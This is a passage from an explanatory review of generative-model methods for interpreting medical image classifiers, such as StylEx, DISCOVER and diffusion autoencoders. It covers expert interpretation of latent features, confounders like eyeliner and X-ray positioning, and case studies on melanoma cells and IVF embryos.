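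A feature passed if this happened in more than X% of the images in both classes, or in more than 2X% of the images in at least one class. X was usually about 10, and the team adjusted it by hand for each classifier so that roughly ten features remained. As in AttFind, a feature also had to move the prediction in opposite directions when raised and lowered.

This rule counts images instead of averaging changes in the logit as AttFind does, so a few very large changes can't dominate the ranking. But a threshold on probability favours features that act on borderline images. Four standard deviations is also a large step, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large steps can produce unrealistic pictures.

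The rule left 42 latent features across the eight classifiers, and the panel had time for 15. For each type of image, one expert chose them for clarity, realism and lack of overlap, so they can't show how often specialists can interpret such features. Lang and colleagues report that the experts sometimes saw a change but could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. Choosing changes that look physiologically plausible may also have removed some artefacts before the panel saw them.

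### How the panel reached an interpretation

The chest X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists with expertise in social factors, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist.

The panel first practised on edited images of cats and dogs. For each medical feature, the panel then saw five animated images along with the changes in the classifier's predictions.

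1. The clinicians described what changed in the picture.
2. The social scientists and other non-clinical experts read those notes and added their own.
3. Every member reviewed all the notes and searched the literature in their own field.
4. The panel met to discuss the feature and to list studies that could test its interpretation.

The panel did not have to agree, and it recorded several explanations when more than one was plausible. The organisers used written prompts to ask about possible influences beyond biology, such as the layout of hospital rooms and how staff use the equipment. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents this kind of review as a general framework.

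Later reviewers read the clinicians' notes first, so their readings were not independent, and the paper does not report how often members agreed before the discussion. Even a visible change can be named inconsistently. Darker chest X-rays raised the score for "abnormal", and the paper calls the darkening over-exposure in its results but underexposure in its abstract.

In a summary with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) sort the interpretations into four categories: known associations, associations in the literature that deserve further statistical checks, new associations, and probable confounding or other bias.

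### Signs that doctors already knew

For cataract, one latent feature added spokes that ran from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and another dimmed the red reflection from the retina. Both changes are established signs of cataract and raised the cataract score. Enlarging the left side of the heart raised the score for an abnormal chest X-ray. Narrowing the retinal arteries raised the score for high blood pressure.

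These results serve as positive controls, because a method that failed to find spokes in a cataract classifier would be hard to trust on anything less familiar. They are more informative when the sign wasn't used to label the images. For example, the smoking labels didn't come from the retinal images, but wider retinal veins still raised the smoking score, consistent with earlier studies that linked wider vessels to smoking.

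A known sign can still have more than one explanation. Wide retinal veins are also associated with cardiovascular disease, which is common among smokers. The panel noted that it would be hard to find otherwise comparable smokers without such disease, so the classifier may be detecting either a consequence of smoking or an illness that smokers often have for several reasons.

### Why eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin

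Two of the latent features for low haemoglobin look equally good in a ranking, since both visibly change the image and raise the classifier's score. One makes the blood vessels on the white of the eye less prominent, and the other makes the eyeliner on the upper lid thicker and denser. The panel accepted the first as a known sign of anaemia, because blood with less haemoglobin leaves the tissue paler. It judged the second a probable confounder, because women wear eyeliner more often than men and also tend to have lower haemoglobin.

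Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and low haemoglobin affects 12% of the women and 4% of the men. Half the women and none of the men wear eyeliner. Among the women, wearing eyeliner is unrelated to haemoglobin.

| Group | People | Low haemoglobin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With eyeliner | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Without eyeliner | 1,500 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Women with eyeliner | 500 | 60 | 12% |
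| Women without eyeliner | 500 | 60 | 12% |

In the whole group, people wearing eyeliner are nearly twice as likely to have low haemoglobin, so a classifier can improve its predictions by detecting eyeliner. Among women, the difference disappears. The traversal would look the same in either case, because it only shows how the classifier responds.

Lang and colleagues could partly check this because most of their classifiers also predicted sex and whether the person was over 60. They could measure how each edit changed those predictions too. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of "female" as well as that of low haemoglobin, which supports the panel's reading. However, training a network to predict sex can teach it to detect eyeliner, and the sex and haemoglobin outputs share most of their layers. A classifier trained on haemoglobin alone might rely on eyeliner less.

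The first step toward settling the matter is to compare the measured haemoglobin of women of the same age with and without eyeliner. If their haemoglobin levels don't differ, eyeliner is only a stand-in for sex and age.

To test whether the classifier responds to eyeliner, a clinic could photograph the same women with and without it on the same morning. Their haemoglobin would be practically the same both times, so a consistent change in the score would have to come from the makeup. Real photographs would also rule out the possibility that the generator had changed something else along with the eyeliner, such as the colour of the eyelid. To find out how much the classifier's accuracy depends on makeup, one could calculate its AUC separately for men and for women without makeup. The panel suggested a similar analysis by sex, as well as tests on people with darker skin or lighter-coloured eyeliner,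 because the data set had little variety in either.

### Collarbones, camera position and missing patients

Some confounders come from how a hospital takes its images. Raising the collarbones relative to the top of the lungs lowered the chest X-ray classifier's score for Black race. Collarbones appear higher in portable X-rays than in standard ones. Staff usually take portable X-rays from the front at the patient's bedside, whereas they take standard ones from behind while the patient stands.

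In this data set, bedside X-rays made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients and 75.1% of everyone else's, which fits the direction of the edit. The panel had expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays, because in the US they go to hospital more often for several chronic conditions.

Camera position may explain why the classifier responds to the collarbones, but it can't explain most of its ability to predict race. Based on the counts, someone who knew only how each X-ray was taken, and guessed "Black" for the standard ones, would reach an AUC of about 0.53, while the classifier's AUC is 0.96. Training and testing a classifier on standard X-rays alone would show whether the response to the collarbones disappears.

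Changing another feature thickened the corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. Average blood sugar also rises with age, so clinicians who had not been told the direction of the effect expected a thicker ring to raise the score for high blood sugar, but it lowered the score. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere. Researchers who knew the data suggested that the older people who remained were therefore relatively healthy, which would explain the result. Lang and colleagues then plotted blood sugar and eye disease against age and found support for this explanation. The plots matter because panels can usually find an explanation that fits a surprising result.

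### Associations without an established explanation

A paler eyelid margin raised the score for high blood sugar. The panel suggested the classifier might be detecting changes in the meibomian glands, which produce oil along the edge of the eyelid and are more often diseased in people with diabetes. It also listed other possibilities, including makeup, medication and irritants. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the glands of people whose blood sugar is known, and comparing people of similar age and sex who wear no makeup. Lang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for research and say doctors shouldn't use eyelid colour alone for screening.

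In retinal photographs, making the vessels of the choroid (the layer behind the retina) more visible raised the score for "male", although earlier research had suggested the reverse. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or eye pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this collection, but it had no data on either.

More conspicuous bones raised the race classifier's score for "Black". Studies have reported that average bone density varies among racial groups, but the panel declined to infer a biological difference because race is a social category and the data set had no information on nutrition or environmental exposure, both of which can affect bones.

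### Choosing the features by eye

In all these cases, the search measured how each change affected the classifier before a person named it. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* (Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed, 2023) leaves out this measurement. The paper uses images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. A classifier labels each image normal or abnormal, and the paper's method is meant to give a reason for the label, such as "ulcer".

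They trained a StyleGAN2 on 200,000 unlabelled pictures and factorised its 512-number latent space to get 512 candidate directions. Each direction is a fixed combination of the numbers, so moving along it plays the same role as changing one latent feature. A gastroenterologist with 28 years' experience looked at images generated for the candidates and picked the directions that fitted the task. The dictionary has five entries: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcer and polyp.

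Relevance was therefore a doctor's judgement about what should matter in an abnormal picture. Vats and colleagues did not measure how moving along each direction changed the classifier's score. The directions they left out included those for debris, intestinal fluid and the type of capsule camera, which could become confounders. If sicker patients had more often swallowed one model of camera, the classifier could have learnt to recognise that model, but the dictionary has no entry for camera type.

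To explain a new picture, a second network encodes it and returns the dictionary entry closest to the encoding. This network never uses the classifier's internals or its response to an edit. If two classifiers both label a picture abnormal, one because of an ulcer and the other because of the camera, the method gives the same explanation for both. It can describe what is in the picture, though Vats and colleagues report no figure for how often the description is right. Using the classifier to score images along the ulcer direction would be a simple way to test whether it responds to ulcers.

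### Testing an attribute that a classifier should ignore

StylEx searches for properties that nobody has specified. When researchers already suspect a particular property, they can test whether a diagnostic classifier depends on it. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test and applies it to self-reported race in chest X-rays.

They want the classifier to be counterfactually invariant, meaning that its prediction would stay the same if only the attribute were different:

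$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\,|\,do(A=a), Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\,|\,do(A=a'), Z=z]$$

Here ŷ is the prediction, A is the attribute, a and a′ are any two of its values, and Z is everything else that determines the image, such as anatomy. The notation do(A = a) means setting the attribute to a while leaving the rest unchanged, rather than selecting patients who already have that value. The equation must hold for every value z of Z.

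Nobody can X-ray the same patient as a member of another racial group, so a generative model has to supply the second image. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a code z₀. A further network then finds a direction m(z₀) and shifts the code along it by a step of size λ:

$$\tilde{z}_0 = z_0 + \lambda\,\frac{m(z_0)}{\lVert m(z_0)\rVert}$$

Training finds the direction that minimizes the mutual information between the shifted code and race. A diffusion model takes this code and the desired race and produces a new code, which the decoder turns into an image. This combination is a disentangled conditional latent diffusion model.

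For each test image, the program generates one version for every value of the attribute and runs the classifier on all of them. A paired t-test then compares two quantities calculated from the predictions. If their average difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, the classifier is judged to depend on the attribute. The printed formula for the two quantities seems to contain an error. The second quantity is a sum over all racial groups, so with three groups it would be three times the first even for a perfectly invariant classifier. The definition above is a better guide to what the test is meant to detect.

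Ma and colleagues first used artificial data, where they knew the right answers for 1,000 classifiers. They then trained 100 classifiers on each of two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They scored every classifier by the share of cases in which changing the attribute did not change its prediction, and counted classifiers scoring below 0.8 as biased.

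| Data | Biased classifiers detected | Nearly invariant classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The last column is well above 5%, but some of those alarms may be justified, because a classifier with a grade of 0.85 still depends on the attribute in some cases. The test did better than two common fairness measures, which compare groups of real patients. One of them, demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group, so it can flag an accurate classifier because a disease is more common in one group.

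The results on real X-rays are weaker evidence than those on artificial data. No true counterfactual images exist for real patients, so Ma and colleagues calculated the grades using codes from their own generative model. If that model changes something besides race, both the grade and the test can be wrong in the same way. They acknowledge that the grade is only a proxy.

They also checked the generator with two separate networks. One could tell real X-rays of Black and white patients apart with an AUC of 0.98, but its AUC fell to about 0.56 when the X-rays from one group were converted ones. The other was trained to distinguish real from converted images of healthy patients and did only slightly better than chance. These checks show that the conversion is convincing, but not that it leaves signs of disease unchanged.

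An enlarged heart is a case where it might not. The panel for the StylEx study noted severe racial disparities in heart disease and high blood pressure. If Black patients in a collection have larger hearts on average, heart size carries information about race. Training then favors a code without heart size, and the diffusion model may enlarge the heart when it draws a "Black" version of the X-ray. A classifier for enlarged hearts would correctly respond to the change, but the test would report bias. Radiologists assess this condition by comparing heart width with chest width, so measuring both in the original and converted images would show whether the generator had changed them.

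## Melanoma cells and IVF embryos: ranking latent features by their link to the classifier

StylEx ranks latent features by editing each one and scoring the result, which can take millions of decoded images. Another method needs less computation because it ranks the features without editing them. The analyst encodes every image, runs the classifier, and calculates how strongly each latent feature correlates with the classifier score. The analyst then has to decode and inspect only the top few features. Two systems from overlapping research teams use this method. The first was applied to cancer cells in which people could see no telling difference, and the second to embryos that embryologists already grade by eye.

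### Cells that look alike

Melanoma is a skin cancer that, like most cancers, kills mainly by metastasis, the spread of tumour cells to other organs. In a 2021 article in the journal *Cell Systems*, Assaf Zaritsky and colleagues asked whether the appearance of single living melanoma cells shows how readily their tumour spreads. Andres Nevarez, one of the article's four joint first authors, reprints it in full in *Surveying the metastatic single cell state* (2022).

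The cells came from patients with stage III melanoma. Earlier researchers had transplanted pieces of these tumours repeatedly between mice with weak immune systems. Tumours that spread to many distant organs counted as having high metastatic efficiency, and those that spread mainly to the lungs counted as low. The high-efficiency tumours came from patients who died of the disease, and the low-efficiency ones from patients cured by surgery and chemotherapy. Seven tumours had a known metastatic efficiency, four low and three high.

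The team placed the cells sparsely on a slab of collagen, a protein found in skin, and filmed them for at least two hours at one frame per minute. They used phase-contrast microscopy, which makes transparent cells visible without staining. The collection also included cells from two more tumours of unknown efficiency, six established melanoma cell lines and two lines of normal pigment cells. In total, it contained more than 12,000 cells and about 1.7 million images.

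Most of the cells in both groups were round, stayed roughly in place and had small bulges forming on their surface. Measurements of outline shape and movement couldn't separate the two groups of tumours either.

### An autoencoder that knows nothing about metastasis

The generative model is an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture of one cell into a code of 56 latent features, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The model replaces a VAE's KL term with a discriminator that takes codes as input instead of images. The discriminator learns to distinguish the codes of real cells from randomly drawn codes, and the encoder learns to produce codes that are hard to distinguish from the random ones.

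The team trained the autoencoder without class labels, so training did not favor a separate latent feature for metastasis. The advantage is that they could train it once, on all 1.7 million images, and then use the same 56 features for several small classifiers, some trained on fewer than 1,000 cells per class.

Nevarez and co-authors checked that distances between codes reflect differences between cells. Adding more noise to a code made the decoded picture differ more from the original, and moving in a straight line from one cell's code to another's changed the picture gradually. A cell's code was also closer to its own code 100 minutes later than to a neighbouring cell's code.

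In another check, the team filmed four of the tumours together on several days. For three of them, codes from the same tumour on different days were about as far apart as codes from different tumours on the same day. The codes reflected day-to-day differences in things such as the collagen or the microscope's alignment. Any of these could become a confounder if one kind of tumour was filmed mostly on certain days.

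### Predicting which tumours spread

The classifier uses linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of features that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. For a cell with latent features z₁ to z₅₆, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, the score is

$$s = b + \sum_{k=1}^{56} w_k z_k$$

where training sets the weights w_k and the constant b. The team averaged each cell's features over its film before scoring it. To test the method, they held back all the cells of one tumour, trained on the other six, and repeated this for each tumour. In a stricter version, they held back one tumour's cells from one day and trained on nothing from that tumour or that day.

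| Test | Tumour held back | Tumour and day held back |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for single cells | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Groups of cells classified correctly | 7 of 7 tumours | 32 of 49 tumour-days |

An AUC of 0.71 is modest, and one cell's score is weak evidence about its tumour. Averaging over many cells makes the prediction much better, which is how the classifier got all seven tumours right. The stricter test gives almost the same AUC, so single cells were about as easy to classify on an unfamiliar day. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier had not learnt to recognise filming days. The share of groups classified correctly is much lower, at 65%, probably in part because each group contains fewer cells.

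### Feature 56

The team then correlated each latent feature with the classifier's score, separately for each tumour, using a classifier that had not been trained on that tumour. In all seven tumours, the correlation for feature 56 was outside the range of every other feature. It was strongly negative, so low values of feature 56 went with high metastatic efficiency.

With only seven tumours, a single feature can easily separate the three aggressive ones from the other four by chance. There are 35 ways to choose three tumours from seven, so a feature that varied at random from tumour to tumour would place the aggressive three together at one end of its scale with a probability of 2/35, or about 6%. Among 56 such features, about three would do so. The seven correct predictions are stronger evidence, because a feature that separated the tumours by chance wouldn't help to classify a tumour that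 the classifier had never seen. Guessing would get all seven right once in 128 attempts.

### Correlation and effect can disagree

A correlation describes unedited images. It doesn't directly measure what happens to the score when somebody changes the feature, and for a linear classifier the difference is easy to write down. With features in standard deviations, the correlation between feature k and the score is

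$$\text{corr}(z_k, s) = \frac{1}{\sigma_s}\Big(w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}\Big)$$

where σ_s is the standard deviation of the score and ρ_jk is the correlation between features j and k. Raising feature k by one standard deviation changes the score by w_k alone. The sum on the right is what the feature borrows from others that vary along with it.

Take two latent features, A and B, with a correlation of 0.8, and two invented classifiers.

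| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Correlation of A with score | Correlation of B with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second classifier | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first classifier doesn't use B, yet its score has a 0.8 correlation with B. The second classifier's score depends strongly on B, but their correlation is exactly zero because B's direct effect cancels the correlation that comes from B's link to A. Ranking features by correlation would therefore place B high for the first classifier and low for the second.

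If the latent features are uncorrelated, the sum is zero and both rankings agree, at least for a linear classifier. The melanoma autoencoder was not trained to make its features uncorrelated. Feature 56 is not an example of the first kind of error, because changing it did change the score. But the second kind could still have caused one of the other 55 features to be missed.

### Exaggerating the cell

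To see what feature 56 looks like, the team first lined up real cells in order of their value on it, but they saw no pattern because the cells differed in so many other ways. They then took the code of a single cell, moved feature 56 from −3.5 to 3.5 standard deviations while holding the other 55 fixed, and decoded each step. Using a single cell removed the differences between cells, and moving the feature beyond the values found in real cells made its effect large enough to see.

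Towards the high-efficiency end, the cell grew pseudopodial extensions, which are foot-like protrusions from its edge. It also became brighter at its edge and inside, which the team interprets as increased light scattering. The same changes appeared in many cells. Changing the other features one at a time didn't produce both changes together.

Feature 56 is thus entangled, and the traversal can't show whether the protrusions or the brightness separate the tumours, or whether both do.

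The classifier takes the code as its input, so its score has no reconstruction gap. But this also weakens the evidence from Nevarez and co-authors that the score moved in the expected direction as they changed feature 56. With a linear classifier, that movement follows from the feature's weight, whatever image the decoder produces. Connecting the score with the visible change would require encoding the exaggerated picture again and scoring the new code.

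### Checks on real cells and in mice

Film of real cells is another way to make that connection. A cell's score and its value on feature 56 both fluctuate from frame to frame, and the team confirmed that they move in opposite directions. The team then looked for cells that crossed from "low" to "high" during filming. One did so in less than ten minutes and became visibly brighter, as the exaggerated images had suggested. Following one cell is useful because most of its other properties stay nearly the same over such a short time.

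The team couldn't confirm the protrusions in the films and suggests that they are too subtle to see within the feature's natural range. So only the change in brightness has support from unedited images. Those images link brightness only to the score, since nobody knows whether the cell's ability to spread changed in those ten minutes.

A lamp or a badly aligned microscope can also alter brightness. The team simulated changes in illumination for one tumour and found the classifier robust to them, and the test on unfamiliar days also suggests that it is robust. They don't know what in the cell scatters the light, but one possibility is structures such as lysosomes, the cell's recycling compartments.

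A mouse experiment tested metastasis directly. The team applied the seven tumour-trained classifiers to the six established cell lines, which were not in their training data. All seven ranked the A375 line as the most metastatic and the MV3 line as the least. The cells' histories suggested the opposite, since A375 came from a primary tumour, while MV3 came from a lymph node metastasis and had a reputation for spreading aggressively.

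The team injected 100 cells under the skin of each of five mice per cell line. Visible metastases appeared outside the lungs in all five mice with A375 and in one of the five with MV3. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

The MV3 tumours grew faster at the injection site, so the researchers ended that part of the experiment after 24 days. The A375 mice lived for 35 days, which gave their tumours eleven more days to spread. The result still holds if, as the team assumes, the amount of tumour limits spreading more than time does. A group of A375 mice examined on day 24 would make the result stronger.

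The mouse results support the classifier's prediction, and A375 cells did have lower values of feature 56 than MV3 cells. But the mouse experiment doesn't support the interpretation of that feature as protrusions and brightness, because it changed neither. The highly metastatic tumour cells also didn't move faster in the dish, although cells with more protrusions might be expected to. The team hypothesizes that the protrusions may instead go with signals that help cells survive and multiply.

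### Why one feature was enough

Finding feature 56 was lucky. When the team retrained the same kind of autoencoder on the same images, the random order of the training data led to a different code, in which several features correlated with metastatic efficiency. In the original code, features 26, 27 and 36 stood out for another task, distinguishing between cells taken from patients' tumours and cells from established lines.

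In such cases the team moved all the latent features at once, each in proportion to its weight in the classifier:

$$z' = z + \lambda\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here λ is the size of the step and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. This is the direction in which a linear score rises fastest. Moving in this direction in the retrained model again produced protrusions and brighter cells, so the interpretation doesn't depend on one training run, although the feature's number and how neatly it was isolated did depend on the run.

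The exaggerated images suggested that cells from patients' tumours take a wider range of non-round shapes than cells from cell lines. One exaggerated cell also broke into pieces, which the team identifies as an artefact of pushing the latent feature too far beyond real values.

Moving along all the weights shows everything the classifier responds to in one sequence, so it loses the main benefit of a traversal, which is showing one feature at a time. If the second autoencoder had come first, the analyst would have had a good classifier and a list of several moderately correlated features, each possibly a mixture. Training an autoencoder only to reproduce images does not encourage it to gather what the classifier uses into a few separate features.

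### DISCOVER builds the ranking into training

Zaritsky later worked with Oded Rotem and others on a system that builds such a reason into the autoencoder's training. *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement* (Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called DISCOVER, short for DISentangled COunterfactual Visual interpretER. It explains an already trained classifier, which takes pixels as input, as in StylEx. A shorter paper, *DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024), summarises the design, which has three modules trained together on six losses.

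The first module uses two losses to produce good images. One is the adversarial autoencoding loss from the melanoma study, which keeps the latent space smooth enough to move through. The other is a perceptual loss, which serves the same purpose as LPIPS in StylEx.

The second module has a single loss, which penalizes the reconstruction gap as the classifier loss in StylEx does. The melanoma model didn't need a similar loss because its classifier never had to score a decoded image.

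The third module uses the remaining three losses to organise the code. They push the latent features to be uncorrelated and tie a subset of them to the classifier's score. The other features hold whatever else the decoder needs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divided their code in a similar way, but used mutual information instead of the correlation used in DISCOVER.

Both parts of this module address problems in the melanoma study. Tying a subset of the latent features to the classifier makes it less likely that the relevant information is spread across the whole code. Making the features uncorrelated prevents one from ranking high only because it correlates with another, although an uncorrelated feature can still change several visual properties at once.

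### From ranking to picture

After training, the explanation proceeds as follows.

1. Encode a set of test images and run the classifier on them.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between each latent feature and the classifier's score, and rank the features by its size.
3. Take one of the top features and shift it by 3 standard deviations in each direction, holding the others fixed. The sign of the correlation shows which direction belongs to which class.
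4. Decode both versions and map where the picture has changed.
5. Ask a person who knows the subject to name the change.

Shifting a latent feature by 3 standard deviations is meant to exaggerate it, but an image that is already 2 standard deviations from the mean in the same direction ends up at 5, well outside the range of real images.

For step 4, DISCOVER uses the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead of subtracting pixels. The standard formula compares two images within a small window that slides across them. If the pixels in the two windows have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, then

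$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows give 1, and lower values mean that brightness, contrast or pattern differ.

SSIM is much more sensitive to pattern than to brightness. If an edit raises the average brightness of a window from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the pattern, subtraction gives 0.1 at every pixel, but SSIM falls only to about 0.98. If the edit moves an edge within the window, the covariance drops and SSIM falls sharply. The map therefore locates changed outlines well but shows even changes in brightness poorly, and brightness was the only property of melanoma cells that the films confirmed.

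### Dogs, cats and celebrities

Rotem and Zaritsky tested DISCOVER on two familiar tasks. For the first, they fine-tuned a standard network, VGG-19, to tell dogs' faces from cats' faces, using about 5,000 photographs of each. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on 400 test images. For the second, they trained the same kind of network on 15,000 male and 15,000 female faces from CelebA, and it reached an AUC of 0.96 on 2,000 test images. All the images were greyscale and 64 × 64 pixels. They interpreted the top three latent features for each classifier.

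| Classifier | Latent feature | Correlation with score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 6 | 0.54 or 0.64 | Nose, larger in dogs |
| | 1 | 0.53 | Muzzle area, present only in dogs |
| | 3 | 0.50 or 0.49 | Face, longer in dogs |
| Male or female | 2 | 0.68 | Cheeks and jawline, smaller in women |
| | 4 | 0.49 | Eyebrows and hair, thinner hair in women |
| | 3 | 0.42 | Eyes, darker in women |

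Two entries have two values each because the paper's text and figure caption differ. The text gives 0.54 for feature 6 and 0.50 for feature 3, while the caption gives 0.64 and 0.49. The order of the features is the same either way.

The discrepancy affects how complete the explanation looks. If the latent features are exactly uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the score add up to the share of its variation that a weighted sum of the features can account for. Real features are never perfectly uncorrelated, so the totals are approximate. For dogs and cats, the three features account for 82% with the values in the text and 93% with those in the caption. For the faces, the figure is 88%. In each case little is left for the other features, which suggests that training did concentrate the relevant information. But high values are expected, because training pushed the features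 to correlate with the score.

The correlations also come from unedited images. Rotem and Zaritsky report no flip rates or average score changes for the edited images, so there is no figure to compare with StylEx's 25% for cats and dogs. A person can see that a larger nose makes the picture more dog-like, but this test does not measure how much it changes the classifier's output.

The list differs from the one StylEx produced for cats and dogs, which began with the mouth, the pupils and the ears. The two lists don't contradict each other, because the systems explained different classifiers and a pupil covers very few pixels in a 64 × 64 picture. The images were also grey, so no purely colour-based property could have appeared.

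Several of the named changes still combine more than one trait. One feature changes both the cheeks and the jawline, and another changes both the eyebrows and the hair. According to the paper, earlier research had also found that cheeks, eyes and eyebrows differ between men's and women's faces. The darker eyes could also come from make-up in the celebrity photographs, which would make them a confounder like the eyeliner in the haemoglobin study. The researchers named the changes themselves and did not test whether other viewers would choose the same words.

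### Embryo size, outer layer and cavity

The main application of DISCOVER is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where embryologists choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. They usually judge embryos at the blastocyst stage, about five days after fertilisation. A blastocyst is a hollow ball whose outer layer, the trophectoderm, later forms most of the placenta. Inside are a fluid-filled cavity, the blastocoel, and a clump of cells on one side, the inner cell mass, which develops into the fetus. Common grading schemes assess how far the blastocyst has expanded and the quality of the trophectoderm and the inner cell mass.

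A conference abstract by Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) describes the data as 11,211 time-lapse videos from three IVF centres. The team trained a neural network to distinguish high-quality from low-quality blastocysts, then used DISCOVER to explain it. Embryologists examined the exaggerated images and named the leading features.

The top two features were blastocyst size, which reflects the blastocyst's expansion, and trophectoderm quality. Embryologists had annotated the embryos for known properties, so the team could compare each latent feature with those annotations as well as with the embryologists' impressions of the exaggerated images. Rotem and colleagues describe this confirmation as quantitative and systematic. It is a stronger basis for naming a feature than the tests on faces, because annotations of real embryos don't depend on the images the decoder generates.

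No annotation corresponded to the third feature. An expert embryologist identified it as the appearance of the blastocoel, which looked denser and more granular in the high-quality versions. Grading schemes include the blastocoel's volume but not this texture. The conference abstract concludes that characteristics of the blastocoel other than its volume are also associated with quality.

The cavity's grainy texture, the third feature, may be a real discovery, but it needs more checking than the first two. A microscope image of a blastocyst shows the cavity through the outer layer, the trophectoderm, so the cavity could look grainy simply because the trophectoderm has many cells. The third feature would then partly repeat the second. One could check this by measuring the texture in unedited images and testing whether it still correlates with the classifier's score among embryos with the same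 trophectoderm grade.

The classifier predicts a quality label, so none of these edits shows that a larger embryo with a grainier cavity is more likely to result in a birth. In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), Kritsotaki, Diamantidis and colleagues find that readers in this field often take explanations of a model for biological causes, although the underlying data are observational. They also note that most studies come from a single centre and that few researchers have tested their models elsewhere. The embryo videos came from three centres, which is better than usual, but the team collected them retrospectively.

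Rotem and colleagues also applied DISCOVER to a classifier that separates MRI scans of healthy brains from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

### Explaining one embryo

An embryologist assessing an embryo needs to know why the classifier gave it that rating. DISCOVER can rank the interpreted properties for a single image as well as for the whole collection, and the ranking differs between embryos.

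For example, improving the trophectoderm of a very small embryo might barely change its low score, while in a large embryo the trophectoderm might determine the score. A single correlation across all embryos would not describe either case very well. With a linear classifier, by contrast, the same shift in a feature changes every embryo's score by the same amount. Rotem and colleagues report that they determined the reasons for individual decisions quantitatively and verified them empirically.

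An explanation of this kind lets the embryologist disagree with the classifier about a specific feature, which a single number for quality does not allow. If the classifier gives an embryo a lower score because of its size, and the embryologist knows that it was photographed early, the embryologist has reason to discount the score.

### The missing inner cell mass

Embryologists used three properties to label the embryos, and DISCOVER found only two of them. According to the conference abstract, it did not identify the third, the inner cell mass, as a feature that drives the classifier.

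This failure is unusually informative because the difference between the classes is known. People used the inner cell mass to label embryos as high or low quality, but the classifier may not rely on it. There are at least three explanations for its absence.

The classifier may not need to assess the inner cell mass. If good embryos tend to be good in every respect, two of the grades largely predict the third. Suppose the quality label is the sum of three equally important grades. If the grades were unrelated, a classifier that looked only at size and trophectoderm could account for 67% of the variation in the sum. If each pair of grades had a correlation of 0.5, it could account for 89%. Learning to assess the inner cell mass, a small clump of cells that is often hard to see in a single image, might then improve the classifier only slightly. The abstract suggests that other properties may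 together have carried the information in the inner cell mass.

The second possibility is that the classifier does use the inner cell mass but the decoder doesn't draw it well. The loss on classifier scores should discourage this, but it only requires the total score to be right, so the generator could make up for a blurred inner cell mass by slightly enlarging the embryo.

Or the code may contain the inner cell mass without having a separate feature for it. The information could be spread across several latent features, each with a weak correlation, or the inner cell mass could change together with embryo size and go unnoticed because the change in size is much easier to see.

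Covering the inner cell mass in the original images should leave the score nearly unchanged under the first explanation and change it under the other two. Because covering has the weakness noted for occlusion, this test would need a control in which an equally large patch elsewhere in the embryo is covered. Embryologists could also grade the inner cell mass in the unedited reconstructions. If those grades don't match the grades of the originals, the decoder has lost the inner cell mass. If they do match, correlating the original grades with every latent feature, including the low-ranked ones, would show which features carry the information.

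## Cells, tumour tissue and photographs: using diffusion models as decoders

If a decoder blurs an embryo's inner cell mass, its edited images can't show whether a classifier uses that structure. Diffusion models lose far less detail, but they have no short list of numbers to edit. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) added one in *Diffusion Autoencoders* by training an encoder together with a diffusion model, which serves as the decoder.

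### Two codes for one image

A diffusion autoencoder turns an image into two codes. The semantic code has 512 latent features and holds the overall content, such as the shape of a face. The noise code is as large as the image and holds fine detail.

Training uses only the semantic code. The program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The value of a_t falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where little but noise remains. A network estimates the noise from x_t, the step number t and the semantic code z. The encoder and this network train together to reduce the squared error of the estimate. Under heavy noise, x_t retains little of the image, so the estimate is more accurate if z describes what the image contains.

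Preechakul and colleagues decode with a version of step-by-step denoising that has no random element, so the same z and starting noise always produce the same image. The process can also run backwards, from a photograph to the starting noise that would reproduce it, which is called the noise code.

An edit then takes four steps.

1. Encode the image to obtain z.
2. Run the denoising backwards, using z, to obtain the noise code.
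3. Change z and keep the noise code.
4. Denoise from the noise code, using the changed z.

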